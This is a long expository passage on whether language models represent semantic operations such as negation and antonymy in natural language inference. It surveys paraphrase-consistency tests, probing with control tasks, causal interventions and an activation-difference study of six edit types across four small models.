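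The frequency cue works because broader words are usually more common. "Whisper" entails "talk", and in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, the broader verb in such pairs is on average about three times as frequent. A model could therefore do fairly well on abstraction and specification by comparing how common two words are, without representing which is broader. Llama's 70.6 per cent shows that it doesn't rely on frequency alone.

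A model can also answer questions about a sentence by relying on what is plausible instead of on the sentence's structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested a Claude model on deeply nested sentences. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model got 80.9 per cent of easy questions right when the sentences described plausible events and 43.0 per cent when they didn't. Reasoning raised these figures to 94.6 and 91.9 per cent, nearly closing the gap. On hard questions, it raised accuracy from under 20 per cent to only about 60 per cent.

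Errors can reveal a shortcut that an overall score hides. *VakyArth* (2026) tests four models on figurative and indirect language from India. When the correct label was "contradiction", the models answered "entailment" 53.8 per cent of the time and "contradiction" only 23.1 per cent. Literal reading would explain this bias towards one wrong label better than random confusion would.

### Same meaning, different answer

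If a model works out labels from meaning, it should give the same label when a hypothesis is reworded without changing its meaning. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested this on six models fine-tuned on MNLI. They kept only the pairs that a model had labelled correctly and used a language model to write ten rewordings of each hypothesis. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face".

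A rewording counted only if the NLI model under test predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. Two people also checked a sample of 100 and judged 99 per cent equivalent. Still, at least one of the ten rewordings changed the label for 12.9 per cent of the MNLI pairs. The average was 23.7 per cent on SNLI and another collection, neither of which the models had trained on. These changes are inconsistent with the models' own predictions of equivalence, because if two hypotheses entail each other, a premise that entails one must also entail the other.

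A typical rewording may change far fewer than 12.9 per cent of labels. If only one of the ten rewordings changed the label in each affected pair, the average rewording would change 1.3 per cent of labels. Most changes were also mild. At least one rewording changed the label for 13.4 per cent of the entailed MNLI pairs, but only 2.8 per cent of them switched to "contradiction" under any rewording.

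Arakelyan and colleagues left larger language models to future work, and no one seems to have repeated their NLI experiment on current ones. Related tests suggest the problem persists. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which covers 13 models, paraphrasing changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23 per cent of factual or mathematical questions.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing semantic operations. They wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each. Some changes, such as a double negation, keep the answer the same, while others, such as adding a single "not", reverse it. A model passes a family, meaning a question and its variants, only if it answers all five versions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9 per cent of the original questions right but passed only 60.3 per cent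 of the families. If it had answered every version as accurately as the originals, and its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 95 per cent.

The failures depended on the kind of change. GPT-5.4-mini handled 98.7 per cent of passive rewordings but only 72.4 per cent of contrapositives, which turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Part of that drop may occur because a contrapositive can require an extra reasoning step to reach the same answer. The full GPT-5.4 passed 86.6 per cent of families both with and without extended reasoning, but the equal overall scores hid different failures. Extended reasoning raised its score on nested negations from 50 to 94 per cent. Its score on quantifiers fell from 92 to 20 per cent because it kept answering "Cannot be determined" when an answer did follow.

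High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent answers on NLI pairs either. Blanck and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Srikanth and Rudinger, who had a language model split hypotheses into smaller claims. If a premise entails the whole hypothesis, it must also entail each claim, but models with high accuracy on the original pairs did not reliably give answers that fit this rule.

### Reasons for a label

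One could also ask a model why it chose a label. Judging its answer against human explanations is difficult, because people often agree on a label for different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI for which people explained labels that the pairs already had. Its eight types include word meaning, logical conflict, information missing from the premise, and knowledge of social norms. Of 1,002 pairs with at least three explanations each, 61.2 per cent had explanations of more than one type, although all the explanations for a pair defended the same label. For a pair involving a sweatshirt and a tank top, one person wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and another that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

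These types are not semantic operations. "Tall and short are not the same" counts as word meaning, while "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as logical conflict, yet both rely on the same antonyms. People may therefore agree about the operation more often than the 61.2 per cent suggests.

The e-SNLI writers were also explaining labels that other people had chosen. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same types of reason to two datasets in which annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves. In one, agreement on the type of reason averaged 0.76 out of 1 when four annotators chose the same label, and 0.56 when they split two against two. In the other, the figures were 0.62 and 0.60, so agreement on the label barely predicted agreement on the type of reason. Some annotators also gave the same type of reason for different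 labels. For example, two pointed to something the premise didn't mention, but one answered "neutral" and the other "contradiction".

Ordinary NLI pairs often have no single reason that a model should name. Pairs made by a known edit are better for checking the reason a model gives, because the experimenter knows what changed.

In the *LiTEx* experiments, GPT-4o assigned 58.3 per cent of the human explanations to the right type. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 31.3 per cent, and a BERT model trained on the task scored 70.2 per cent. GPT-4o and two other models also wrote their own explanations, which were closer to the human ones when the prompt described the eight types. But the prompt also gave them the correct label, so their explanations cannot be records of how they reached it.

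When a model chooses a label and then explains it, the explanation may show that the model can identify negation, which the label alone can't show. It doesn't show that identifying negation helped produce the label, because the model writes the explanation afterward, in a new computation with both sentences and the label as input. For example, a model could answer "contradiction" merely because the hypothesis contains "not", then compare the sentences when asked for a reason and correctly write that the hypothesis denies what the premise states.

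When a model is asked to explain before giving a label, the label can depend on the explanation, but it doesn't have to. The model can still choose the label because the hypothesis contains "not". An experimenter could test this by replacing the explanation with a wrong one and seeing whether the label changes to match. They could also supply a wrong label and ask for a reason. If the model justifies "neutral" as readily as "contradiction" for the same pair of sentences, its explanations depend more on the label than on the sentences.

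### New wordings with every label

The strongest test using only a model's answers would pair each operation with every label, so that knowing the operation doesn't reveal the answer, and would use wordings absent from any training or example pairs. Later experiments by McCoy and colleagues show why the test needs both. When they added pairs of every HANS type to BERT's training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to 100 per cent. They then withheld some types. When the added passive premises appeared only in entailed pairs, BERT got every non-entailed passive wrong, and when they appeared only in non-entailed pairs, it got every entailed one wrong. In both cases, BERT had apparently learned which label goes with a passive instead of what a passive means.

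The gains from training BERT on HANS-like pairs transferred only partly to new material. McCoy and colleagues also tested comparisons, such as one animal being nastier than another, which HANS doesn't contain. Accuracy on non-entailed comparisons rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short ones, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

For the company sentences, the example pairs could express negation with "did not", and the test pairs could use "failed to" or "none of". Replacing a noun with a narrower one should preserve entailment after "failed to hire", as it does after "did not hire". The test should also use new nouns and verbs, include narrower nouns that are more common than the broader ones, and give credit for a family of related pairs only if the model answers every pair correctly, as Gu and Chen do.

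A model that passed the test is very unlikely to have relied on a surface cue, a fixed link between operation and label, or familiar vocabulary, but it still might not represent the operation. The model is given the edited hypothesis but not the entailed one it came from. Given "The company hired new engineers" and "The company hired new software engineers", it could check for a situation in which both are true and another in which only the first is. If both situations are possible, the label is "neutral". This method works for any wording and doesn't require identifying the narrower noun as the reason for the label.

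A model might also have separate routines for "not", "failed to" and "none of", instead of the common factor that Davies's account requires. An undamaged model would give the same answers either way.

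## Reading operations out of activations with classifiers

Two models can give the same answers but have different activations, and a probe is the simplest tool for finding the difference. A probe is a classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts a property the experimenter already knows, such as the operation that produced the hypothesis. Correct predictions for sentence pairs outside the training data satisfy Harding's information criterion, but they don't show that the language model uses the information.

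### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe for operations, an experimenter runs the model on many labelled pairs and saves the activation h at one layer and position for each pair. The model's own weights stay as they are. A linear probe then computes

p = softmax(Ah + b),

where A has one row of weights for each operation, b has one number for each, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b to raise the probability of the right operation. Each row of A is a direction in the space of activations, so the probe succeeds if pairs with different operations lie apart along such directions. An MLP probe adds a hidden layer, which lets it combine features in more complicated ways.

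Even a linear probe has 24,582 adjustable weights if it classifies six operations from activations of 4,096 numbers. With fewer training pairs than dimensions, it can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so only its accuracy on pairs it wasn't trained on is evidence about the model.

Accuracy also depends on how common each class is, so some experimenters instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a given operation, AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random example of that operation higher than a random example of another. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

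### Random labels as a control

A probe with high accuracy may have learned the property from its training data instead of finding it in the model. For example, if an activation encodes the current word, "engineers", a probe can memorise that "engineers" is a noun, even if the model has no representation of nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "engineers" might always have tag 17. Nothing in its training would lead a language model to represent these tags, so a probe should be able to predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

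On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags. An MLP probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the MLP does nearly as well on random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, but Aljaafari and colleagues use that word for a geometric measure, so "control gap" is clearer here. The gap was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP.

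The control gap can also change which layer looks more important. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but the control gap was larger on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to recover there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether high accuracy on a control task shows that a probing method is learning a lot by itself. Its method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, but other tests indicated that it learned little by itself. The score was probably high because a random tag still depends on the word, and the activations contain the word. High control accuracy can therefore come partly from the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring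 the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule requires more bits, even if it eventually becomes accurate.

A control task for semantic operations could assign each changed word a random operation label, so that "staff" is always labeled negation and "fired" abstraction. A probe that learned these labels as easily as the real ones would probably be relying on vocabulary. Testing on words absent from training would prevent this, because the probe would have no way to predict their random labels.

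Many experimenters shuffle labels across whole examples instead, which is a weaker check. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones were at least 99.97 per cent accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of the 50 per cent baseline. This shows that the first result didn't come from fitting noise. But a probe for negation that only detected the word "not" would pass the same test, since "not" predicts the real labels and doesn't predict shuffled ones. When two properties are correlated like this, a large gap between real and control accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations encode the intended property than Barez and colleagues suggest.

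A better control tests for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by estimating a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for operations would shuffle the operation labels only among hypotheses with the same NLI label and the same kind of changed word.

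### Comparing two words with a linear probe

Another safeguard is to train the same classifier on something simpler than the model's activations, such as the text itself or word vectors that don't change with the sentence. Chen and Gao (2022), in *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT and four related models with such fixed vectors, probing for several kinds of information that natural logic uses.

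One task was to mark each word's context as upward monotone, downward monotone or neither. The best fixed vectors scored 51.9 per cent. A linear probe on DeBERTa, the strongest of the five models, scored 54.9 per cent, and an MLP probe scored 65.7, so there is only slight evidence that these models represented monotonicity. A linear probe on DeBERTa did better at finding the phrases that make two sentences contradict each other, scoring 78.5 per cent against 42.4 for the best fixed vectors. The study's control gaps are less trustworthy than its accuracies. For monotonicity in one model, the reported gap of 43.0 points is larger than the 38.1 per cent accuracy it was supposedly calculated from.

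In a third task, the probe received the vectors of two words and judged whether they correspond, as "saxophone" in a premise corresponds to "instrument" in a hypothesis. For the smaller BERT, a linear probe scored 57.4 per cent, below the 60.6 per cent of the best fixed vectors, while an MLP probe scored 89.0. The linear probe's poor result is easy to explain. It gives each word a score and adds the two scores, and no such sum can pick out matching words in general. Suppose the probe should accept saxophone–instrument and man–person but reject saxophone–person and man–instrument. Writing s for the score of the first word and t for the score of the second, it needs

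s(saxophone) + t(instrument) > 0 and s(man) + t(person) > 0,

s(saxophone) + t(person) < 0 and s(man) + t(instrument) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in each line gives the same four terms, but their total is positive in the first line and negative in the second, which is impossible. A linear probe can succeed only if the vectors already contain the result of comparing the words. The probe scored 83.8 per cent on DeBERTa, which suggests that this model had made at least part of the comparison.

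By the same argument, linear probes can be used to test for antonymy. If the last activation only recorded the verbs of both sentences, a linear probe could not accept hired–fired and bought–sold while rejecting hired–sold and bought–fired. Success on such crossed pairs would be evidence that the model had compared the verbs. The six-operation data contain no crossed pairs, because antonymy is the only operation that replaces the verb.

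A probe trained to detect an operation could instead be detecting the label, which is also easy to read from activations. In the bachelor's thesis *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) trained linear probes for the three NLI labels on sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. The probes clearly beat their controls in the middle and later layers for all four languages, including Japanese in Olmo 3 7B, a mostly English model whose prompted answers collapsed in Japanese. The label probes may themselves have relied on word overlap, which would help considerably in separating neutral pairs from the rest. In the English data, premise and hypothesis shared an average of 35.7 per cent of their words in neutral pairs, compared with 61.0 per cent for entailment and 66.3 per cent for contradiction.

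### Information the task does not need

Better controls help to identify what a probe has found, but they can't establish that the model needs it. To test this need directly, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained NLI models on data in which a property could not help predict the label. They used only MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't indicate the label. They trained a second set of models on the same number of ordinary pairs and probed both sets for tense, using different verbs in the probe's training and test sentences.

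The probes were about equally accurate on both kinds of model. For a network that adds up word vectors, accuracy was 82.2 per cent after training on past-tense pairs and 82.4 per cent after ordinary training, where chance was 50 per cent. Similar experiments with singular and plural subjects and objects gave similar results. Across all the models for which a property was not useful for the training task, accuracy ranged from 72 to 83 per cent.

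Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 71 per cent. That was still above chance, and it remained about the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

They also built an artificial task to test whether networks retain pure noise. Premises and hypotheses were strings of the letters a and b, and a premise entailed a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect its presence well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors retained less of this information.

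All of these networks were much smaller and simpler than current language models, and none was a transformer. The problem is probably worse in a transformer trained to predict text, because almost anything about a sentence can help to predict the next word, including whether it is negated and whether its verb is the opposite of an earlier one. Training can therefore lead the model to encode information about operations whether or not it uses that information to choose an NLI label. Removing the information tests more directly whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2021) did this in BERT and found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the model's predictions.

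### "Melted the butter" and "caused the butter to melt"

A classifier can score perfectly by detecting a property that correlates with the intended one. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) studies two ways of describing causation. "The chef melted the butter" suggests that the chef did it in the usual way, while "The chef caused the butter to melt" suggests something less direct, such as leaving it in the sun. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, people chose the longer form for about 85 per cent of events in which something came between the cause and its effect.

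They first tested three NLI models on 188 pairs, with hypotheses such as "The chef did this in an unusual or indirect way". DeBERTa predicted "neutral" every time, and the other two nearly always did. "Neutral" is defensible by the usual NLI standard, because neither form strictly specifies how the butter melted. The expected labels also came from linguistic theory, not human annotators.

Linear probes then separated the two forms with 100 per cent accuracy at layers 4 to 11 of DeBERTa's 24. This could mean that DeBERTa represents the difference without using it, but Butnaru and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly tracked sentence structure. As a test, they replaced "caused" with verbs that keep the sentence structure but don't imply indirect causation, as in "The chef wanted the butter to melt" or "The chef watched the butter melt". Probes that depended on indirect causation should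 not have separated these sentences from "The chef melted the butter", but accuracy was 87.5 per cent at layers 4, 8 and 12, and 97.5 per cent at layers 16 and 20.

One of the original forms always contains "caused" and "to" and the other contains neither, so a classifier that looked for either word in the text would also score 100 per cent. The accuracy of 50 per cent at layer 0 is consistent with the probes detecting only these words. The probes read the activation of a special token that DeBERTa puts at the start of every input, and before the first layer that token's vector is the same for every sentence. The rise to between 80 and 99 per cent over the next three layers may have happened only because attention brought information about the words into that token's activation.

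It is unclear whether DeBERTa represents anything specific to causation. At layer 4, the probes were more accurate on the original sentences than on the controls, and accuracy for single types of control sentence was only 55.6 per cent. Butnaru and colleagues think early layers may carry some signal about causation. It would be more informative to train a probe to tell "caused the butter to melt" from "allowed the butter to melt" and test it on new verbs of melting, breaking or opening, though the probe could still succeed by recognising the word "caused".

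Probes for negation need the same kind of control. "The company did indeed hire new engineers" has nearly the same structure as "The company did not hire new engineers" but the opposite meaning, so a probe for negation should group the first sentence with "The company hired new engineers".

### Operations in written reasoning

The most thorough use of such controls comes from a study of a different kind of operation. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, looked at the steps that language models write out when they solve mathematical problems. They distinguished eight operations:

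- extracting a fact from the problem
- translating words into symbols
- breaking the problem into parts
- recalling a formula
- deducing a conclusion
- rearranging an equation
- doing arithmetic
- stating the final answer

They collected 500 to 700 correct solutions for each of three models and each of two datasets, and had GPT-5 divide the solutions into passages and name the operation in each.

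To check these names, seven people labelled a sample of 84 passages, with three people labelling each one. All three agreed on 50 passages, and at least two agreed on 81. GPT-5 gave the majority's answer for 64 of the 84, or 76.2 per cent. That is far above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, but it means perhaps a quarter of the labels used to train and test the probes are debatable.

For each operation, the probe compares the average activation of its passages with the average of all others. After reducing the activations to seven dimensions, it uses the direction

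d = (μ − μ′) / ‖μ − μ′‖,

where μ is the average for the operation, μ′ is the average for the rest, and dividing by the length of the difference makes d a vector of length 1. A new passage gets a high score if its activation extends far along d. Jeong and colleagues compared this probe with a classifier that saw only which words a passage contained and another that saw only its position in the solution.

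| Model | Position only (AUROC) | Text only (AUROC) | Activations (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Classifiers can often identify the operation from the words alone, but they do better with activations in all three models. For breaking a problem into parts, activations have no advantage on one measure, because models introduce this step with stock phrases.

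Further tests checked whether the probes relied on particular shortcuts. The probe for Qwen3-8B still scored 0.919 when passages contained words typical of a different operation. It scored 0.917 on passages in which half to three quarters of the tokens were digits or mathematical symbols, although arithmetic was hard to identify in these passages. Jeong and colleagues also checked whether a passage's score was closer to that of a passage with the same operation and different words, or to that of one with a different operation and similar words. It was typically closer to the passage with the same operation in all eight cases, but for recall, algebra and arithmetic the difference could have been due to chance.

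The probes also worked on new problem sets without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.938 on graduate-level science questions and 0.948 on mathematics problems. This matters because the original training and test data overlapped slightly. For Qwen3-8B, 14 of the 608 questions appeared in both.

These controls make a simple vocabulary cue unlikely, but they don't show that the activations contain more than the text does. The text-only classifier saw an unordered collection of words from one passage, while the activations could also reflect word order and everything that came before. Preventing the first token of a passage from attending to the previous 30 tokens lowered that token's score for the right operation, so the earlier text mattered. GPT-5 had assigned all the labels by reading the text, and a good enough text classifier should be able to recover them the same way. The gap between 0.849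 and 0.937 therefore partly measures how much more information a language model extracts from text than a classifier using unordered words does.

Operations in written reasoning are poor evidence about operations that a model never writes out, because a model writing "Recall that the area of a circle is πr²" must carry some information about recalling a formula to produce the sentence. Jeong and colleagues describe their labels as approximate descriptions of what the text expresses, not of hidden cognitive states. When a model answers an NLI question with the single word "contradiction", it writes nothing about negation or antonyms. The operation's name comes from how the experimenter constructed the sentence pair. Finding the operation in the model's activations would then be better evidence of how the model processed the two sentences, provided that the operation can't be identified from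 the changed words alone. Even then, the experimenter's edit might not correspond to any step that the model takes.

### Antonyms, broader words and narrower words

Three of the six NLI operations depend on relations between words, and a study of these relations comes closer to the question. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three bland sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and trained linear probes to classify the relation. The training and test pairs shared no words. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer; chance is 20 per cent.

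| Second word, relative to the first | Example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | happy, sad | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Narrower | dog, beagle | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Broader | dog, animal | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonym | happy, joyful | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Unrelated | dog, table | 55% | 68% | 93% |

The figures for Llama are high for pairs of entirely new words, so the probe is unlikely to have simply memorised word pairs. But it could be using other cues, such as prefixes, which mark many of WordNet's antonyms, including "possible" and "impossible". It could also use word frequency, since broader words tend to be more common, as Cheng and colleagues found for verbs. Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy also inflates the results slightly.

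Diera and Scherp then swapped the two words, so that a broader second word became a narrower one and vice versa. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer after the swap, making it wrong wherever it had been right. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88 to 81 per cent for one relation and from 89 to 65 per cent for the other, so the activations carry information about direction, though unevenly. When they changed the sentence to "A occurs with B", average accuracy across Llama's layers fell from 72 to 47 per cent, but accuracy at the best layer held up. Diera and Scherp infer that the relation is still present and attribute the drop to probes poorly adjusted to the new wording. A probe trained on one wording can therefore miss information that is present in another.

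They also intervened on the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. For each relation, they chose the 256 features in Llama with the largest weights in a probe. Adding these features to unrelated word pairs shifted the probe's answer towards the chosen relation in 66 to 79 per cent of cases. Removing them changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 24 per cent of cases for synonyms and 62 per cent for antonyms. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. In the two smaller models, the effects were weak or unstable.

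The features for broader words were easy to add but hard to remove, which suggests that Llama holds the information in several places.

As Diera and Scherp acknowledge, all of these effects are changes in the probe's answer, not in Llama's output. They selected the features because the probe gave them large weights, so it is unsurprising that changing those features changed its answer. The experiment shows that a small part of Llama's dictionary is enough to carry the signal. Testing whether Llama uses those features to decide that "fired" contradicts "hired" would require looking at Llama's own answers.

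### A readable state with no effect on the prediction

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, did look at the model's own predictions, in a setting where they could calculate exactly what a good predictor should represent. They generated sequences of symbols with hidden Markov models, which have a hidden state that changes at random according to fixed probabilities. At each step, the current state produces a visible symbol, also at random. Someone who sees only the symbols can never be sure of the state, but can calculate the probability of each state. An ideal predictor needs this list of probabilities, called the belief, to predict the next symbol.

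They gave the sequences to Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, and trained linear probes to recover the belief from its residual stream. For one process with three hidden states, probes that could use enough dimensions recovered the belief nearly perfectly from the first layer onward. To see whether the model used this information, they performed an interchange intervention. They ran the model on one sequence, replaced its activation at a single layer and position with the activation from a second sequence, and checked whether the next prediction changed to the one that suited the second sequence.

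The intervention worked at many layers. But when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, it failed at layers 0 to 2, although the probes already recovered the belief well there. It failed even when Dai and colleagues replaced the entire activation, so the information at that layer and position was not enough to determine the prediction, whether or not a linear probe could find it. A plausible reason is that later layers can still get the relevant information from earlier positions, which the intervention leaves unchanged, so the belief may still affect the prediction even if this early copy of it doesn't.

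A second comparison, at the same layers, was between the belief and the estimates of a simpler predictor. This predictor estimates the next symbol from the current one alone, using how often each symbol has followed it so far. Probes could recover its estimates both for the slow, noisy process and for one in which each symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. In the second process, where the simple predictor is almost ideal, inserting its estimates from another sequence changed the model's predictions nearly as well as inserting the belief. In the slow, noisy process, inserting them had essentially no effect. The model seems to have relied on these estimates only where they were useful.

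Probes also recovered the belief well in OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, but interventions failed completely, even when they replaced the whole activation. Interventions could also fail when a probe identifies operations at a very early layer, as Aljaafari and colleagues' classifier does in one model, because the later layers may work out the label some other way.

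## Six operations compared as changes in activation

A probe trained on single activations must separate the operation from everything else the model has encoded about the two sentences. Aljaafari and colleagues make this easier by comparing activations before and after they edit an entailed hypothesis. They conclude that models encode part of the relation between a hypothesis and its premise, not only the label. However, much of their evidence would look the same if the models only encoded which words had changed.

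### The 1,800 edits

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote 300 examples of each operation. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise entails, and an edited version of that hypothesis. The prompt defined the operation, listed suitable word pairs, specified the label before and after the edit, and required Claude to replace any example that failed a checklist. The last two columns of the table give the median length of the hypotheses in tokens, with the range in brackets.

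| Operation | Example of the edit | Label after the edit | Original hypothesis | Changed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | hired → did not hire | contradiction | 6 (3–13) | 8 (4–14) |
| Antonymy | hired → fired | contradiction | 5 (4–6) | 5 (4–6) |
| Quantification | some → no | contradiction | 10 (5–15) | 11 (6–16) |
| Abstraction | engineers → staff | neutral | 9 (5–13) | 11 (8–15) |
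| Specification | engineers → software engineers | neutral | 6 (4–11) | 6 (4–11) |
| Co-hyponymy | engineers → designers | neutral | 8 (4–12) | 8 (4–13) |

Co-hyponyms are words that fall under the same broader term. For example, engineers and designers are both employees. A seventh operation, replacing a whole with one of its parts, failed in a pilot because the labels were inconsistent.

A program then checked that every record had the required fields, but the appendix on data generation mentions no human check of the labels. When two researchers checked 300 pairs written by GPT-4 for *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, they agreed with the labels on all of the contradictions and 99 per cent of the neutral pairs, but only 84 per cent of the entailments. For three other models, they agreed with 62 to 73 per cent of the entailment labels. Wrong entailment labels could matter here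 because every example in the six-operation data starts from a hypothesis that is supposed to be entailed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than those models and had a stricter prompt, so it probably made fewer such errors.

Aljaafari and colleagues ran the sentences through Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Google's Gemma 3 4B. These models are small by current standards, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers recorded the residual stream, the attention heads' output and the MLP's output at every layer, which gives twelve combinations of model and component.

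### From differences to a selectivity ratio

For example *i* of an operation, the activation difference at a given layer is

Δᵢ = h(premise, changed hypothesis) − h(premise, original hypothesis).

An operation therefore has 300 differences, each a vector of 2,048 to 3,072 numbers, depending on the model. To find the operation subspace, Aljaafari and colleagues subtract the average difference from all 300, a step called mean-centring. They then stack the results as the rows of a matrix D and apply singular value decomposition (SVD):

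D = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the rows' squared length lies along them. The first four span the operation subspace. Using four is a convention, but the results ranked in much the same order with two or eight.

Selectivity compares how far different operations' differences extend into this subspace:

ρ = (average of ‖proj(Δ)‖² for the operation's own examples) / (average of ‖proj(Δ)‖² for the other operations' examples)

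Here proj(Δ) is the projection of a difference onto the subspace, and the formula uses the differences before centring. A ratio of 1 means that the operation's own differences are no larger in its subspace than the other operations' differences.

A made-up case with two dimensions, two operations and two examples of each shows how the parts fit together. The subspace here has one direction instead of four.

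| | Differences | Average | After centring | Direction found by SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | (10, 3), (10, −3) | (10, 0) | (0, 3), (0, −3) | (0, 1) |
| Antonymy | (2, 2), (4, 2) | (3, 2) | (−1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Along negation's direction, the squared projections are 9 and 9 for negation and 4 and 4 for antonymy, so negation's selectivity is 9/4 = 2.25. Along antonymy's direction, they are 4 and 16 for antonymy, which average 10, and 100 and 100 for negation, so antonymy's selectivity is 10/100 = 0.1. This is below 1 because negation's large average shift happens to lie along the direction in which antonymy varies.

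### Subspaces that overlap

In the real data, selectivity was modest and classification was very accurate. The table gives the best value of each measure and the layer where it occurred, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model (layers) | Component | Selectivity | Layer | Six-way accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (28) | residual stream | 1.34 | 25 | 94.4% | 9 |
| | attention | 1.51 | 18 | 93.4% | 26 |
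| | MLP | 1.41 | 16 | 96.6% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | residual stream | 1.26 | 27 | 94.9% | 12 |
| | attention | 1.30 | 27 | 93.4% | 12 |
| | MLP | 1.27 | 27 | 95.9% | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini (32) | residual stream | 1.16 | 30 | 98.9% | 31 |
| | attention | 1.52 | 28 | 95.6% | 12 |
| | MLP | 1.90 | 24 | 98.7% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | residual stream | 1.35 | 31 | 99.9% | 7 |
| | attention | 1.70 | 31 | 99.8% | 25 |
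| | MLP | 2.07 | 27 | 84.8% | 28 |

Selectivity is near 1 in the early layers and peaks between 59 and 97 per cent of the way through the model. It is highest in the MLP for Phi-3 and Gemma, and in attention for the two Qwen models. Averaged over the twelve combinations, selectivity is 2.13 for abstraction, 1.96 for quantification, 1.88 for co-hyponymy, 1.21 for specification and 1.03 for negation. Selectivity for negation and antonymy falls below 1 in several combinations.

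To get the accuracy figures, Aljaafari and colleagues projected the differences onto the subspaces and trained a linear probe to classify them by operation. They trained it on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest, repeating this so that every example was tested once. Guessing would score 16.7 per cent. The Gemma MLP has the highest selectivity in the table but the lowest accuracy, so the two measures don't always rise together.

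A third measure, the silhouette score, compares a difference's average distance to others of the same operation (a) with its average distance to those of the nearest other operation (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

All twelve average scores were negative, from −0.04 to −0.23, so a typical difference lay closer to examples of another operation than to its own. This is consistent with the probe results, because a line can easily separate points on two long parallel strips even when the two ends of one strip are much further apart than neighbouring points on different strips. Aljaafari and colleagues also calculated the scores after reducing the data to two dimensions with t-SNE, a visualisation method that distorts distances, and they treat the scores as secondary evidence.

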